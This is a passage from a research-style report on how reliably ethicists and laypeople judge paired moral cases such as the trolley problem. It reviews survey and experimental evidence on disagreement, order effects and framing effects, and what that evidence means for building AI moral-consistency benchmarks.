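A second estimate avoids that problem. Among philosophers who picked a side, 83% favored switching and 28% favored pushing. The table shows that almost everyone who would push would also switch. If the same people picked a side in both cases, about 55% (83% minus 28%) favored switching but opposed pushing.

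If a benchmark builder paired Switch with Footbridge and asked philosophers whether both should get the same verdict, they might answer in line with their own verdicts on the two scenarios. Two randomly chosen philosophers would then agree about 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. They agree more often on each scenario alone, 71% of the time on Switch and 60% on Footbridge, so a builder who checked only those rates would overestimate agreement about the pair.

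Some philosophers who gave both cases the same verdict probably still think the difference between them is relevant, because someone who opposes both switching and pushing may think pushing is much worse.

This pair is unusually hard, and philosophers have argued about it for decades, but it shows that a difference can look minor to one competent ethicist and decisive to another.

### Specialists in ethics

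Benchmark builders recruit ethicists rather than philosophers in general, so specialists' answers matter more. PhilPapers compared respondents who named an area as their specialty with all other respondents. The percentages below leave out respondents who gave none of the listed answers.

| Specialism | Answer | Specialists | Other philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normative ethics | Switch: switch | 87.8% | 82.1% |
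| Normative ethics | Footbridge: push | 24.2% | 29.4% |
| Normative ethics | Moral principles: generalism | 75.9% | 58.6% |
| Applied ethics | Eating both animals and animal products is permissible | 40.6% | 55.1% |
| Applied ethics | Human genetic engineering is permissible | 82.8% | 75.8% |

Specialists in normative ethics, the study of what makes acts right or wrong, agree with one another slightly more than other philosophers do. By the same formula, two specialists would agree 79% of the time on Switch, compared with 71% for non-specialists, and 63% of the time on Footbridge, compared with 58%. Their support for generalism also helps a builder who wants to extend an approval to similar pairs, although about a quarter of those who chose between generalism and particularism favored particularism.

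Applied ethicists, who work on practical questions such as medical or environmental policy, were less likely than other philosophers to accept eating meat, but were about as divided on it. Two applied ethicists chosen at random would agree on whether it is permissible only slightly more than half the time. PhilPapers does not list abortion or capital punishment among the questions on which specialists differed significantly from others.

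Specialists in normative ethics were more willing than other philosophers to flip the switch but less willing to push, so more of them must treat the two cases differently. Subtracting as before puts that share at about 64% for specialists and 53% for other philosophers. Studying ethics may teach people to notice a real moral difference, but people who already find such differences compelling may also be more likely to study ethics, so the gap does not show that the distinction is correct. When reviewing a benchmark, ethicists would be less likely than other philosophers to give the two cases the same verdict. Two specialists would agree on whether the cases deserve the same verdict about 54% of the time, only slightly more often than two other philosophers would.

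### Changes from 2009 to 2020

The first PhilPapers survey had 931 respondents from 99 departments. Some of them also took the second survey, and their answers to both give a rough idea of whether philosophers' views last. PhilPapers measures change by *swing*, which compares an answer's share with the average share of all the listed answers to the same question. A general drift toward responses such as "undecided" therefore does not count as a swing against any view.

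Among people who took both surveys, most swings over the 11 years were under two points. The largest was 5.9 points toward not flipping the switch in the trolley problem. The share who favored switching fell from 74.8% to 67.4%, while the share who opposed it rose from 6.2% to 10.7%. Support for virtue ethics rose 4.4 points, and support for consequentialism fell 4.0 points.

These small swings are weak evidence that individual philosophers are consistent. If 30 people gave up consequentialism and another 30 adopted it, the swing would be zero despite 60 changes of mind. The totals give only a minimum number of changes. On Switch, at least 7.4% of the people who took both surveys must have stopped favoring the switch. The share who changed their answer in any way could be much higher.

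Some of the change on Switch may come from the survey's design. The 2009 survey did not include Footbridge, but in 2020 some respondents saw Footbridge before Switch, and the order of cases can affect moral judgments. Among those who picked a side in 2020, the share in favor of switching was about 12 points lower in one order than in the other. If half of the respondents saw the order that discourages switching, and the other order had no effect, the overall share would fall by about 6 points. Among people who took both surveys and picked a side, the share fell by that amount, from 92% to 86%. The largest shift in the survey may therefore reflect the addition of Footbridge more than a change in what philosophers believe.

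### Clinical ethics consultants

Hospitals employ ethics consultants to advise on difficult decisions, such as whether to continue life support. Not all of them are philosophers, but like benchmark reviewers, they judge varied and detailed cases, whereas the PhilPapers questions are about a few famous ones.

*Clinical Ethics Consultation in Neurology* reports on 27 consultations, 21 of which (78%) ended in consensus among all parties. Thirteen of the 21 led to a recommendation to carry out or continue treatment, and seven to a recommendation to limit it. But the parties discussed each case together, so some may have changed their minds or given way. The consensus rate therefore doesn't show how often two consultants working separately would make the same recommendation, which a benchmark builder needs to know if reviewers approve items independently.

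In *On what grounds?*, Turner, Brummett and Salter asked ethics consultants and educators which references they use in their work, such as books, articles and religious teachings. The answers varied widely, even on the same topics. Kusterbeck, reporting on the study, writes that 95 respondents named 451 references, of which 315 (70%) were each named by only one person.

Consultants who read different things may still make the same recommendation. One might cite a court ruling and another a philosophy article to support withdrawing the same treatment. Turner and colleagues leave open whether this variation reflects real disagreement about cases. If it does not, the consultants resemble the Kantian and the consequentialist who approve the same pair for different reasons.

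## Comparisons of ethicists with laypeople

A benchmark builder could ask laypeople, who are easier to recruit than ethicists, to approve items. If laypeople would approve the same pairs, an ethicist's approval adds little. If they would not, the builder has to decide whose judgment to follow. Researchers have mostly compared the two groups' verdicts on acts and their agreement with principles, so the evidence about judgments of irrelevance is again indirect.

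### Trolley cases in 42 countries

The largest collection of lay answers to the trolley problem comes from Moral Machine, a website designed mainly to study the ethics of self-driving cars. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed the choices of 70,000 visitors who worked through Switch, Footbridge and *Loop* in random order. In Loop, the sidetrack curves back toward the five people, so the boxcar would still kill them if the one person's body did not stop it.

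Averaged across countries, 81% of visitors chose to sacrifice the one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in every country. Among philosophers who picked a side in the PhilPapers survey, a similar share (83%) chose the sacrifice in Switch, but only 28% did in Footbridge. By subtraction, about 30% of the visitors would switch but not push, compared with about 55% of the philosophers, so laypeople would be more likely to approve Switch and Footbridge as a pair that deserves the same verdict.

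Philosophical training may not explain this gap. Of the roughly 20,000 visitors who completed an optional questionnaire, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had a college education. Awad and colleagues cite evidence that younger generations are more willing to accept the sacrifice in Footbridge. A more typical sample of laypeople might have answered more like the philosophers. The visitors also had to choose one of two pictures, whereas philosophers could answer on the PhilPapers survey that the question was unclear or had no answer.

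### "Acceptable" and "ought"

Awad and colleagues asked, "What should the man in blue do?", which is close to PhilPapers' "what ought one do?" But Awad and colleagues describe their results as showing how *acceptable* people find the sacrifice. Other experimenters have asked directly whether a sacrifice is acceptable, and those answers are not comparable with answers about what someone ought to do.

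Suppose that, of 100 people, 30 think a bystander must flip the switch, 30 think the bystander must not, and 40 think either choice is permissible. If a researcher asks whether flipping the switch is acceptable, 70 people should say yes. If the researcher asks what the bystander ought to do, between 30 and 70 could say "flip the switch", because neither answer fits the view of the 40 who think either choice is permissible. A researcher who asked laypeople the "acceptable" question and philosophers the "ought" question could therefore find a gap of up to 40 points between groups with identical views.

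A comparison between ethicists and laypeople is safest when both groups answer the same question, because an act can be acceptable without being required. Smaller changes of wording may be harmless. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett et al., 2018) cites research suggesting that it hardly matters whether a question uses "right", "required" or "should".

### Professors on eating meat

Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011), in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, asked the same questions of 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments in five US states. The response rate was 58%. The professors from other departments are laypeople in philosophy, but their jobs and level of education are similar to those of the ethicists, so neither is likely to explain a gap between the two groups.

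Respondents rated acts on a nine-point scale from "very morally bad" to "very morally good", with "morally neutral" in the middle. The table shows how many rated each act on the stated side of neutral.

| Judgment | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularly eating the meat of mammals is bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Having no organ donor mark on one's driver's license is bad | 60% | 56% | 42% |
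| Regularly donating blood is good | 84% | 80% | 72% |
| Not contacting one's mother at least monthly is bad | 73% | 74% | 71% |
| Regularly voting is good | 90% | 85% | 89% |

A benchmark builder would get much the same answers about voting and contact with one's mother from any of the three groups. A majority of ethicists would call eating meat bad, while a large majority of other professors would not. The average ratings were closer, at 4.0 for ethicists and 4.7 for other professors, where 5 is neutral. Many ethicists evidently thought eating meat was only mildly bad. The groups would therefore look further apart on a benchmark that used the question "Is it wrong?" than on one that used ratings.

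A benchmark builder might want to know whether the groups would disagree about items that vary an animal's species. For example, a farmer might raise and kill a pig for food in one version and a dog in the other. Someone who accepts the first and condemns the second treats species, or something that goes with it, as relevant. Schwitzgebel and Rust's question does not isolate this judgment, because a respondent could object to eating beef over conditions on factory farms and still believe that animals matter much less than people. The researchers considered distinguishing factory-farmed from humanely raised meat, but kept the question simple to avoid confusion.

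Answers to their question about theft show that groups can also use a scale differently. Stealing $1,000 from a host got the worst possible rating from 92% of the other professors but 74% of the ethicists. Schwitzgebel and Rust doubt that this difference is mostly a real disagreement about theft. They suggest that philosophers, who are used to thought experiments about murder, save the bottom of the scale for worse acts. This habit cannot explain the gap on meat, where the ethicists gave the harsher ratings.

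The ethicists differed less from the other professors in their behavior than in their opinions. When asked about their last evening meal, 37% of the ethicists reported eating mammal meat, compared with 45% of the other professors. The ethicists may not have really believed what they said about meat, or they may have believed it and failed to act on it. The second explanation would be no reason to distrust their judgment as reviewers.

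### The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale

Utilitarianism is the form of consequentialism on which the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, counting everyone equally. Kahane and colleagues developed the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to measure how far ordinary people lean toward it. People rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five concern *impartial beneficence*, such as an obligation to give a spare kidney to someone who needs it. The other four concern *instrumental harm*, such as torturing an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds.

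Two online samples of 960 and 282 laypeople averaged 3.58 and 3.50, slightly on the side of disagreement. Kahane and colleagues also recruited 81 people they describe as experts in moral philosophy, although 56% were graduate students. They deliberately approached some institutes that lean toward utilitarianism and others that lean against it. The experts' average would depend on how many people each institute supplied, so it would be a poor guide to the views of ethicists in general.

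The correlation between the two parts of the scale is more informative. It was 0.75 among the experts and 0.14 among the 282 laypeople. Squaring these figures shows that scores on one part account for about 56% of the variation in the other among experts, compared with 2% among laypeople. Recruiting from opposing camps probably raised the experts' figure, since including people with extreme views in either direction strengthens a correlation.

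One of the nine statements, that failing to help someone is just as wrong as actively harming them, is itself a claim that a distinction is morally irrelevant. An expert who agrees with it will probably hold other utilitarian views. If the expert's theory is mistaken, the expert may approve many bad pairs for the same reason. Laypeople's mistakes would probably be less correlated, so a benchmark builder might average them out more easily.

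The experts' answers do not seem to have become more coherent with experience. The correlation was 0.74 among graduate students and 0.78 among more senior people, and years spent in philosophy did not predict scores. Either students learn to connect these ideas early, or people who already connect them are more likely to study moral philosophy.

*Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good* (Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues, 2018) reports separate experiments on philosophers and laypeople. In *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, a discussion with Kahane, Conway says the philosophers were 273 people with a master's degree or doctorate in philosophy, and that the consequentialists among them were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. Laypeople can be willing to do this for a different reason. Conway and colleagues used dilemmas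 in which harming someone sometimes produced the best result and sometimes did not, to separate reluctance to harm from concern for results. Laypeople with antisocial traits were less reluctant to harm but no more concerned about results.

A philosopher and a layperson can thus agree that someone should push the man in Footbridge, the philosopher because of a theory and the layperson because the push does not trouble them. Kahane raises the opposite possibility, that philosophers resemble laypeople more than they appear to. Kant could cite his moral law against pushing the man, but his judgment might really come from the same emotional aversion that other people feel.

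### Bioethicists and the public

*Bioethicists Today* (Pierson, Gibert and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 824 bioethicists in the United States. They were more likely than the public to think abortion permissible but less likely to think it permissible to compensate organ donors. In *Survey bioethicists views on bioethical issues*, a summary for an online forum, Pierson puts the bioethicists' support at 87% for abortion and 15% for paying for organs.

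Such figures depend on the sample and the wording, as two surveys of bioethicists illustrate. Räsänen, Nissinen and Louhiala (2024), in *Comparing the results of two surveys on the views of bioethicists*, compare Pierson's results with their own survey of 200 authors and editors from bioethics journals. In Pierson's survey, 59% thought clinicians may help patients end their own lives on request. In the journal survey, 73.5% accepted voluntary active euthanasia, in which somebody else ends the patient's life. A 14-point gap between bioethicists and the public could therefore have causes other than expertise.

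Religion is one possible cause of the difference. Räsänen and colleagues found that 60.5% of theist respondents disagreed that abortion is permissible, compared with 10% of atheists. If bioethicists are less religious than the public, they would differ from it on abortion even if their training had no effect. Pierson and colleagues found that bioethics is far less diverse than the US population and less diverse than other academic disciplines. Pierson told Kusterbeck that such a field lacks some of the experience and viewpoints it needs to deal with complex issues.

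Two of Pierson's questions come close to testing whether respondents consider a factor morally irrelevant. One was how many chimpanzee deaths it would be acceptable to cause to prevent one expected human death, and the median answer was 14. Someone who thought the difference between the two species was irrelevant would accept at most one, so the typical bioethicist gave some weight to species or to abilities that differ between humans and chimpanzees.

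The other question asked at what age preventing a death matters most, and 63% answered that age makes no difference. Pierson suspects that some respondents could not decide between, say, a child of 10 and an adult of 25, and chose "equally important" to mean "unsure". She thinks many more would have rejected the claim that age makes no difference if asked for a yes or no. Reviewers may likewise tick a box marked "irrelevant" when they are unsure, so a form should include a "don't know" option.

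### Ratings of an ethicist's advice

Besides comparing the two groups' judgments, researchers can ask laypeople to rate an ethicist's work. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) had 900 people recruited online rate advice on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Some of the advice was by Appiah and some by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since superseded. The raters found the model's advice "more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct", according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports no significant difference in nuance.

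These ratings measure perceived expertise, not accuracy. Raters had no answer key, so they could only judge whether the advice seemed correct to them. Advice that confirms what readers already believe will seem correct, and confident, well-written advice may too. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that someone reading quickly might have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah had thought about for a long time.

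Style may also have affected an earlier experiment. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 US adults rated moral explanations without knowing their source, and preferred GPT-4's to those of university students. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to GPT-4's writing style.

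Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, tried to reduce this problem by giving GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate. They also recruited academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, because laypeople might miss subtle flaws. Laypeople chose GPT-4's reply as the more useful of two 59.6% of the time, and experts chose it 55.5% of the time. Only 11 experts made this choice, and the margin of error runs from roughly 34% to 75%, so the experts as a group might prefer either source. A more precise figure would still measure how useful experts find the advice, not how often it is right.

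Writing a reply that appeals to readers is a different skill from spotting a relevant difference between two cases, so these findings do not count against ethicist review. They do mean that a benchmark builder cannot learn how good an ethicist's judgments are by asking laypeople to rate them.

### What a gap could mean

The gap on eating meat has at least three possible explanations. The first is that ethicists may understand the issue better. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) quotes the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that people who know moral concepts and arguments, and have time to think, should reach sound conclusions more often. If the arguments against eating meat are good, we would expect the people who know them best to accept them most often, as the ethicists did.

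The same pattern would appear if people who already worry about animals were more likely to become ethicists, or if ethicists picked up their colleagues' opinions. A survey taken at one time cannot distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would have to follow students from before their first philosophy course, and even then a change of mind could result from social pressure rather than good arguments.

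The groups may also have understood the question differently. An ethicist might take "morally bad" to mean that there is some moral reason against eating meat, while a chemist might take it to mean that people who eat meat deserve blame. Or the ethicist might picture a factory farm and the chemist a small family farm. If such differences contribute to the gap, it should shrink when the question defines "morally bad" and specifies the type of farm.

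A benchmark builder would respond to each explanation differently, by trusting the ethicists, recruiting more varied reviewers or rewriting the item. To find out which explanation applies, the builder can ask reviewers to write down their reasons, then show those reasons to the other group. Suppose an ethicist objects to the family-shop pair because the family will feel the loss more. If lay reviewers reply that they had not thought of that, the ethicist probably noticed something they missed. If they reply that they had imagined a rich family, the item needs a sentence about how well off the family is.

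### Whose judgment a benchmark should follow

Schuster and Kilov distinguish between accepting an AI system's judgment on a controversial moral question because it is likely to be correct and accepting it because it comes from a fair political procedure. The same distinction applies to the judgments behind a benchmark. Builders who follow ethicists mainly appeal to correctness, while those who follow the public can also appeal to fairness.

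Ethicists have a particular advantage in certifying that a feature is irrelevant, because the task requires searching for reasons it might matter, and they know many such reasons, including some from theories they reject. Laypeople's shared opinions can also be wrong. *Discerning What Matters* compares a model that predicts people's moral answers to one that reproduces their mathematical errors, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller.

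However, a benchmark builder has no independent way to identify the best moral experts. Schuster and Kilov point out that a biopsy can settle a disagreement between two dermatologists about whether a mole is cancerous. No similar test exists for a dispute between two ethicists, so a builder who follows one of them is trusting a credential, and nobody has measured how closely that credential is linked to correct judgment.

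One argument for following the public is that the people affected by a model's judgments should have a say in them, though Schuster and Kilov deny that collecting people's opinions is enough to make a system's decisions politically legitimate. Another argument is the *Condorcet jury theorem*, which applies to people who vote independently on a question with two answers. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. But if each voter is more likely to be wrong, the majority becomes even more likely to be wrong as the group grows. When most laypeople and most ethicists disagree, nobody knows which case applies.

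The public's moral views also vary by country. Awad and colleagues found that people in China and Japan were much less willing than Americans to sacrifice one person in the trolley cases. Willingness was higher in countries where people can easily form new relationships (a correlation of 0.67 for the Switch case). One proposed explanation is that endorsing a sacrifice makes a person seem less trustworthy, which matters more where friends are hard to replace. A benchmark builder who wants to follow public opinion has to choose a country, and may be measuring social caution as well as moral belief.

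A builder could instead keep only the pairs that both groups approve. The pair with the red and green shop signs would stay, but the pair with the pig and the dog would probably be dropped, and without it the benchmark could not detect a model that treats animals arbitrarily. Both groups can also make the same mistake. Aristotle, for example, defended slavery in a society that widely accepted it.

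For scoring consistency, requiring both groups' approval is still the best of the three policies. Leaving out a good pair only makes a benchmark less complete, which does less damage than scoring models on a bad pair. A sound objection to a pair also counts equally whether it comes from an ethicist or a layperson.

Builders can still use the disputed pairs if they report how a model compares with each group instead of marking its answers right or wrong. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) did this with the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, comparing 15 models, all now superseded, with laypeople and with philosophers of several schools. Most of the models endorsed impartial beneficence more strongly than laypeople did and also rejected instrumental harm more strongly, a combination that didn't match any of the philosophical schools either.

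## Experiments on case order and wording with professional philosophers

Surveys compare different ethicists' answers, but a sign-off is also unreliable if the same ethicist would have withheld it after reading the cases in a different order or in different words. A change in judgment caused by the order of the cases is an *order effect*, and one caused by rewording a case without changing its facts is a *framing effect*. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman ran two experiments to test philosophers for these effects.

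Both experiments compared groups that saw the same cases in different orders. Nobody answered the same case twice, so the results do not identify which respondents would have changed their answers. Like the totals from the two PhilPapers surveys, they give only a rough minimum. If 54% of one group and 73% of the other choose the same answer, then at least about 19% of respondents would have answered differently in the other order.

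### The 2012 experiment

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested philosophers with graduate degrees, academics from other fields and people outside universities. They used three kinds of case, each built on a distinction philosophers have long debated. Some contrasted harming someone as a means with harming someone as a side effect, as Push and Switch do. Others contrasted acts with omissions, such as snatching a drowning person's life vest and failing to offer them your own. The rest concerned *moral luck*, as when two drunk drivers drive equally badly but one hits a tree and the other hits a girl.

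The table shows the equivalence ratings for Push and Switch, meaning how many respondents gave both cases the same score on a seven-point scale.

| Group | Same score, Switch first | Same score, Push first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% | 15 points |
| Other academics | 55% | 71% | 16 points |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% | 19 points |
| Philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics | 50% | 75% | 25 points |

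Case order shifted the philosophers' verdicts at least as much as everyone else's, and the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, Schwitzgebel gives a simplified explanation. People who see Push first condemn it, and then condemn Switch to match. People who see Switch first accept it, but do not then accept Push. Only the verdict on Switch changes much, so the order determines whether the two verdicts are the same.

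Order effects on the other cases were less regular. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) tabulates them by group. In the life vest case, 38% of philosophers scored the act and the omission the same when the act came first, and 25% when the omission came first. In a similar case about oxygen, the effect was reversed, with 17% giving equal scores when the act came first and 29% when the omission did. A benchmark builder who knew that order mattered could not have predicted the direction of the effect. In the moral luck cases, order moved the equivalence ratings of all respondents by only 8 points in one pair and 4 in another.

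### Principles that shifted with the cases

At the end of the questionnaire, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked about the Doctrine of the Double Effect in general terms. Of the philosophers who had seen Switch first, 62% endorsed it, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first.

The shift was larger when the order of both pairs of cases favored the same kind of rating. Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared philosophers who saw both the trolley and the moral luck cases in orders that favored unequal ratings with philosophers who saw both in orders that favored equal ratings. In the first group, 70% supported the Doctrine, compared with 28% in the second. Among philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%. Demaree-Cotton gives 59% and 40% for these ethicists when only the order of the trolley cases is considered, a gap that could be due to chance in a group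 of about 90 people.

Schwitzgebel thinks many philosophers first reached a verdict influenced by the order of the cases and then chose a principle to justify it. This would be a problem for a benchmark builder who asks reviewers to write down the principle behind each approval and then applies that principle to similar pairs. If the principle depends on the order of the cases on the review form, so does every approval derived from it.

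### The 2015 experiment

In their second experiment, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to give philosophers the best chance of resisting these effects. They recruited through the websites of US university departments, leaving out departments they had contacted for the first experiment. The respondents were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. The philosophers included 104 professors specialising in ethics.

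The researchers asked a random half of the respondents to reflect by considering arguments for and against their initial view, and how they would respond to other versions or descriptions of the case. These respondents then had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. Everyone rated Switch and either Push or Drop, the trapdoor case, in random order. The researchers chose famous cases so that a philosopher who saw one could guess what was coming next.

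| Respondents | Pair | Same score, Switch first | Same score, Switch second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone | Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
| Ethics specialists | Either pair | 26% | 56% |
| Other philosophers | Either pair | 42% | 52% |

Order again affected ratings of Switch the most. On a scale where 4 is neutral and higher scores are worse, the average rating for flipping the switch was 3.2 (slightly good) when Switch came first and 4.2 (slightly bad) when it came second. The average rating for Push changed only from 5.5 to 5.2.

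The ethics specialists' equivalence ratings shifted by 30 points, enough to reverse a panel's majority. But only 99 specialists provided usable ratings. If about half saw each order, the margin of error is roughly 18 points, so the true shift could be from 12 to 48 points. The other philosophers shifted by 10 points, which could be chance. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.06), and Schwitzgebel and Cushman warn against reading much into it because they made many such comparisons. The ethicists in the 2012 experiment also shifted more than philosophers in general, which is suggestive, but that difference could be chance too.

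The two experiments are good evidence that order affects philosophers' ratings of these cases, but they do not settle whether training in philosophy reduces the effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman conclude that the effect was about the same size in philosophers as in other academics. But if equal numbers saw each order, combining the two groups of philosophers gives a shift of about 14 points, compared with about 27 for the other academics. The test of this difference was inconclusive (p = 0.08), and in 2012 the philosophers had shifted slightly more than the others.

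### Lives saved and lives lost

Respondents then faced a choice adapted from a famous experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. An unusual disease will kill 800 people unless somebody acts. Program A will save 200 of them. Program B has a one-quarter chance of saving all 800 and a three-quarters chance of saving nobody. On average, B also saves 200 people:

¼ × 800 + ¾ × 0 = 200.

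A second version describes the same programs by the number of people who will die. Under Program A, 600 people will die, and under Program B, there is a one-quarter chance that nobody will die and a three-quarters chance that all 800 will. The researchers also wrote a similar pair of versions about a nuclear meltdown. Each respondent saw one disaster described in terms of lives saved and the other in terms of deaths.

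In the first of these scenarios they saw, 79% of philosophers chose the risky program when the outcomes were worded as deaths, compared with 32% when they were worded as lives saved. For the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. The gap was slightly, but not significantly, larger for philosophers.

Many benchmark builders use items that resemble this pair more than the trolley cases. Philosophers disagree about whether harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect, but hardly anyone would defend choosing a different program because the wording changed from "saved" to "die". A builder would count a change like this in a language model's recommendation as a failure.

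However, a philosopher who is swayed by the wording of one version might still judge the pair correctly, because a reviewer who sees both versions side by side can subtract 200 from 800 and notice that the outcomes are identical. Schwitzgebel and Cushman report that answers to the second scenario were much closer to an even split, and their regression results imply that about 60% chose the risky program under either wording. Many respondents apparently carried their first answer over to the second scenario, which suggests that they saw the two choices as alike. Framing effects may therefore do more damage when ethicists supply the correct answer to a single item than when they approve a pair.

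### Reflection, familiarity and claimed expertise

The instructions to reflect changed how people answered. The median time spent on the first trolley case doubled from 49 to 98 seconds, and the share of respondents who gave both trolley cases the same score fell from 54% to 39%. But they did not measurably reduce the order effect or the framing effect.

A minute and a half per case may be realistic for a reviewer with hundreds of items to check, but the experiment does not show how order affects an ethicist who spends an hour on a case or discusses it with colleagues. In a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem, Schwitzgebel and Cushman also checked whether authors who present the cases in different orders reach different conclusions. Schwitzgebel reports that they saw no strong relationship.

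Order and framing effects were also not detectably smaller among philosophers who reported familiarity with the material, a stable opinion on it or expertise than among the rest. Of the philosophers, 77% said they were familiar with both the trolley problem and the Doctrine of the Double Effect, 40% said they already had a stable opinion on them and 20% claimed expertise. For framing effects, the figures were 62%, 26% and 13%. Some of these subgroups were small, so the researchers could have missed a modest benefit, but they would probably have detected a large one, such as near immunity.

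Schwitzgebel and Cushman found this surprising. They still doubt that Judith Jarvis Thomson, one of the trolley problem's originators, would have changed her ratings with the order of the cases. If they are right, a benchmark builder might avoid the problem by recruiting people who have published on the exact distinction an item tests. But few items have such a specialist, and people can easily report expertise on a questionnaire without having Thomson's level of it.

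### The effect on principles did not recur

In 2015, order no longer affected philosophers' endorsement of the Doctrine of the Double Effect. Of those who saw Switch first, 59% endorsed it, compared with 62% of those who saw Push or Drop first, a slight difference in the opposite direction from 2012. The margin of error excludes a shift as large as the 16 points found in 2012, at least under the 2015 conditions.

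Unlike the first questionnaire, the second put the disease and meltdown scenarios between the trolley cases and the question about the Doctrine, had no cases about moral luck or omissions, and asked half of the respondents to reflect. Only 66 philosophers took a version close to the original and had not heard of earlier research on how philosophers answer trolley problems. Their endorsement of the Doctrine barely varied with order (55% and 54%), but with so few respondents, the experiment could easily have missed a real shift of 16 points. The most dramatic finding from 2012, the drop from 62% to 29% among ethicists, came from combining the trolley cases with cases about moral luck, so the 2015 experiment did not retest it.

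One result from 2015 does suggest that recent cases can influence philosophers' principles. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether harming one person to help several is better or worse when the harm is face to face. Among philosophers, 32% of those who had seen Drop said that face-to-face harm was morally better than less personal harm, compared with 22% of those who had seen Push. The other academics showed no detectable shift. Together, the two experiments provide much stronger evidence for an order effect on verdicts than for any effect on principles.

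### Rational explanations for the shifts

Many philosophers think the difference between Push and Switch is morally relevant and many do not, so neither equal nor unequal ratings of the two cases are obviously a mistake. But the order of the cases changes how many people rate them equally, and order doesn't affect whether harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. A respondent's answer could still reasonably change with the order or wording if the respondent learned something from it.

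The psychologist David Mandel has offered an explanation of this sort for the disease scenario. People may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved", and "600 people will die" as "at least 600 will die". The certain program might then save more than 200 people in the first version and fewer than 200 in the second, so preferring it only in the first would be sensible. In one of Mandel's experiments, participants who read the numbers as minimums showed the framing effect, and those who read them as exact did not.

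Schwitzgebel and Cushman give two reasons to doubt that Mandel's proposal explains their results. If the different wordings conveyed different outcomes, they should have influenced answers as much in the second scenario as in the first, but the effect of wording almost disappeared in the second. Experts on framing effects also presumably know that the numbers are meant to be exact, yet the wording swayed them too. In a 2013 post on the research methods blog Data Colada, Simmons and Nelson tested the proposal by adding the word "exactly" to the scenario, and the framing effect remained. Mandel's proposal may explain some people's answers, but it is unlikely to explain a 47-point gap among philosophers.

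Even so, the proposal matters for reviewing paraphrases, because two sentences that a benchmark builder considers equivalent may convey different facts to a reader. Reviewers therefore have to check what each version implies as well as what it literally says.

A broader defence applies to order effects. Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, distinguish two things that researchers have called order effects. In a *genuine ordering effect*, people who have seen all the same material judge differently because of its order. In an *updating effect*, people judge each case as they reach it, so those who see a case second have more information than those who see it first. Suppose a reviewer reads about the family shop, realises that the owner will feel the loss of $20, and then wonders whether a cashier at the chain might have to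 repay it. Reading the first case changes their judgment about the chain, but may also improve it.

Horne and Livengood argue that an updating effect is not by itself a reason to distrust a judgment. Memory, perception and testimony are all sensitive to order in this way, so people who distrusted every such judgment would have almost nothing to rely on.

Schwitzgebel accepts that some sensitivity to order is harmless but replies that its size matters. He also doubts that many professional philosophers learned anything new about such familiar cases from a brief questionnaire. His best evidence against the learning explanation is the shift in support for the Doctrine of the Double Effect in 2012. The philosophers answered that question after seeing all the cases, so the shift was a genuine ordering effect by Horne and Livengood's definition. But this shift did not recur in 2015. The equivalence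 ratings shifted in both experiments, but they come from scores that people gave as they went through the cases.

The learning explanation therefore remains possible for the trolley cases, but it is unclear what a philosopher who has taught both cases for years could learn from reading Push that would make flipping the switch seem worse. A direct test would be to let respondents revise both scores after seeing both cases. If order matters only because people have seen different amounts of material, the difference between the two orders should disappear.

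In a comment on Schwitzgebel's blog post, Rickless suggested a third possibility, that order affects which features of a case stand out. Someone who reads Switch first may notice mainly that the agent diverts an existing threat, while someone who has just read about pushing a man to his death may notice mainly that the agent acts and a person dies. Both features are real and arguably relevant, so a philosopher influenced in this way is responding to reasons, but only to some of them. That may be forgivable in a quick rating, but a reviewer's approval is worth less if the order of the cases made them overlook a relevant difference.

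### How many judgments change

Demaree-Cotton estimated how often such effects change someone's judgment by subtracting one group's percentage from the other's. In an experiment by the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, a man lies about a defect to sell his car. Of the participants who first read a version in which the buyer was a stranger, 88% judged the lie worse when the buyer was a friend, compared with 66% of those who read the friend version first. The difference is 22 points, so Demaree-Cotton estimates a 22% chance that order determined a given person's judgment.

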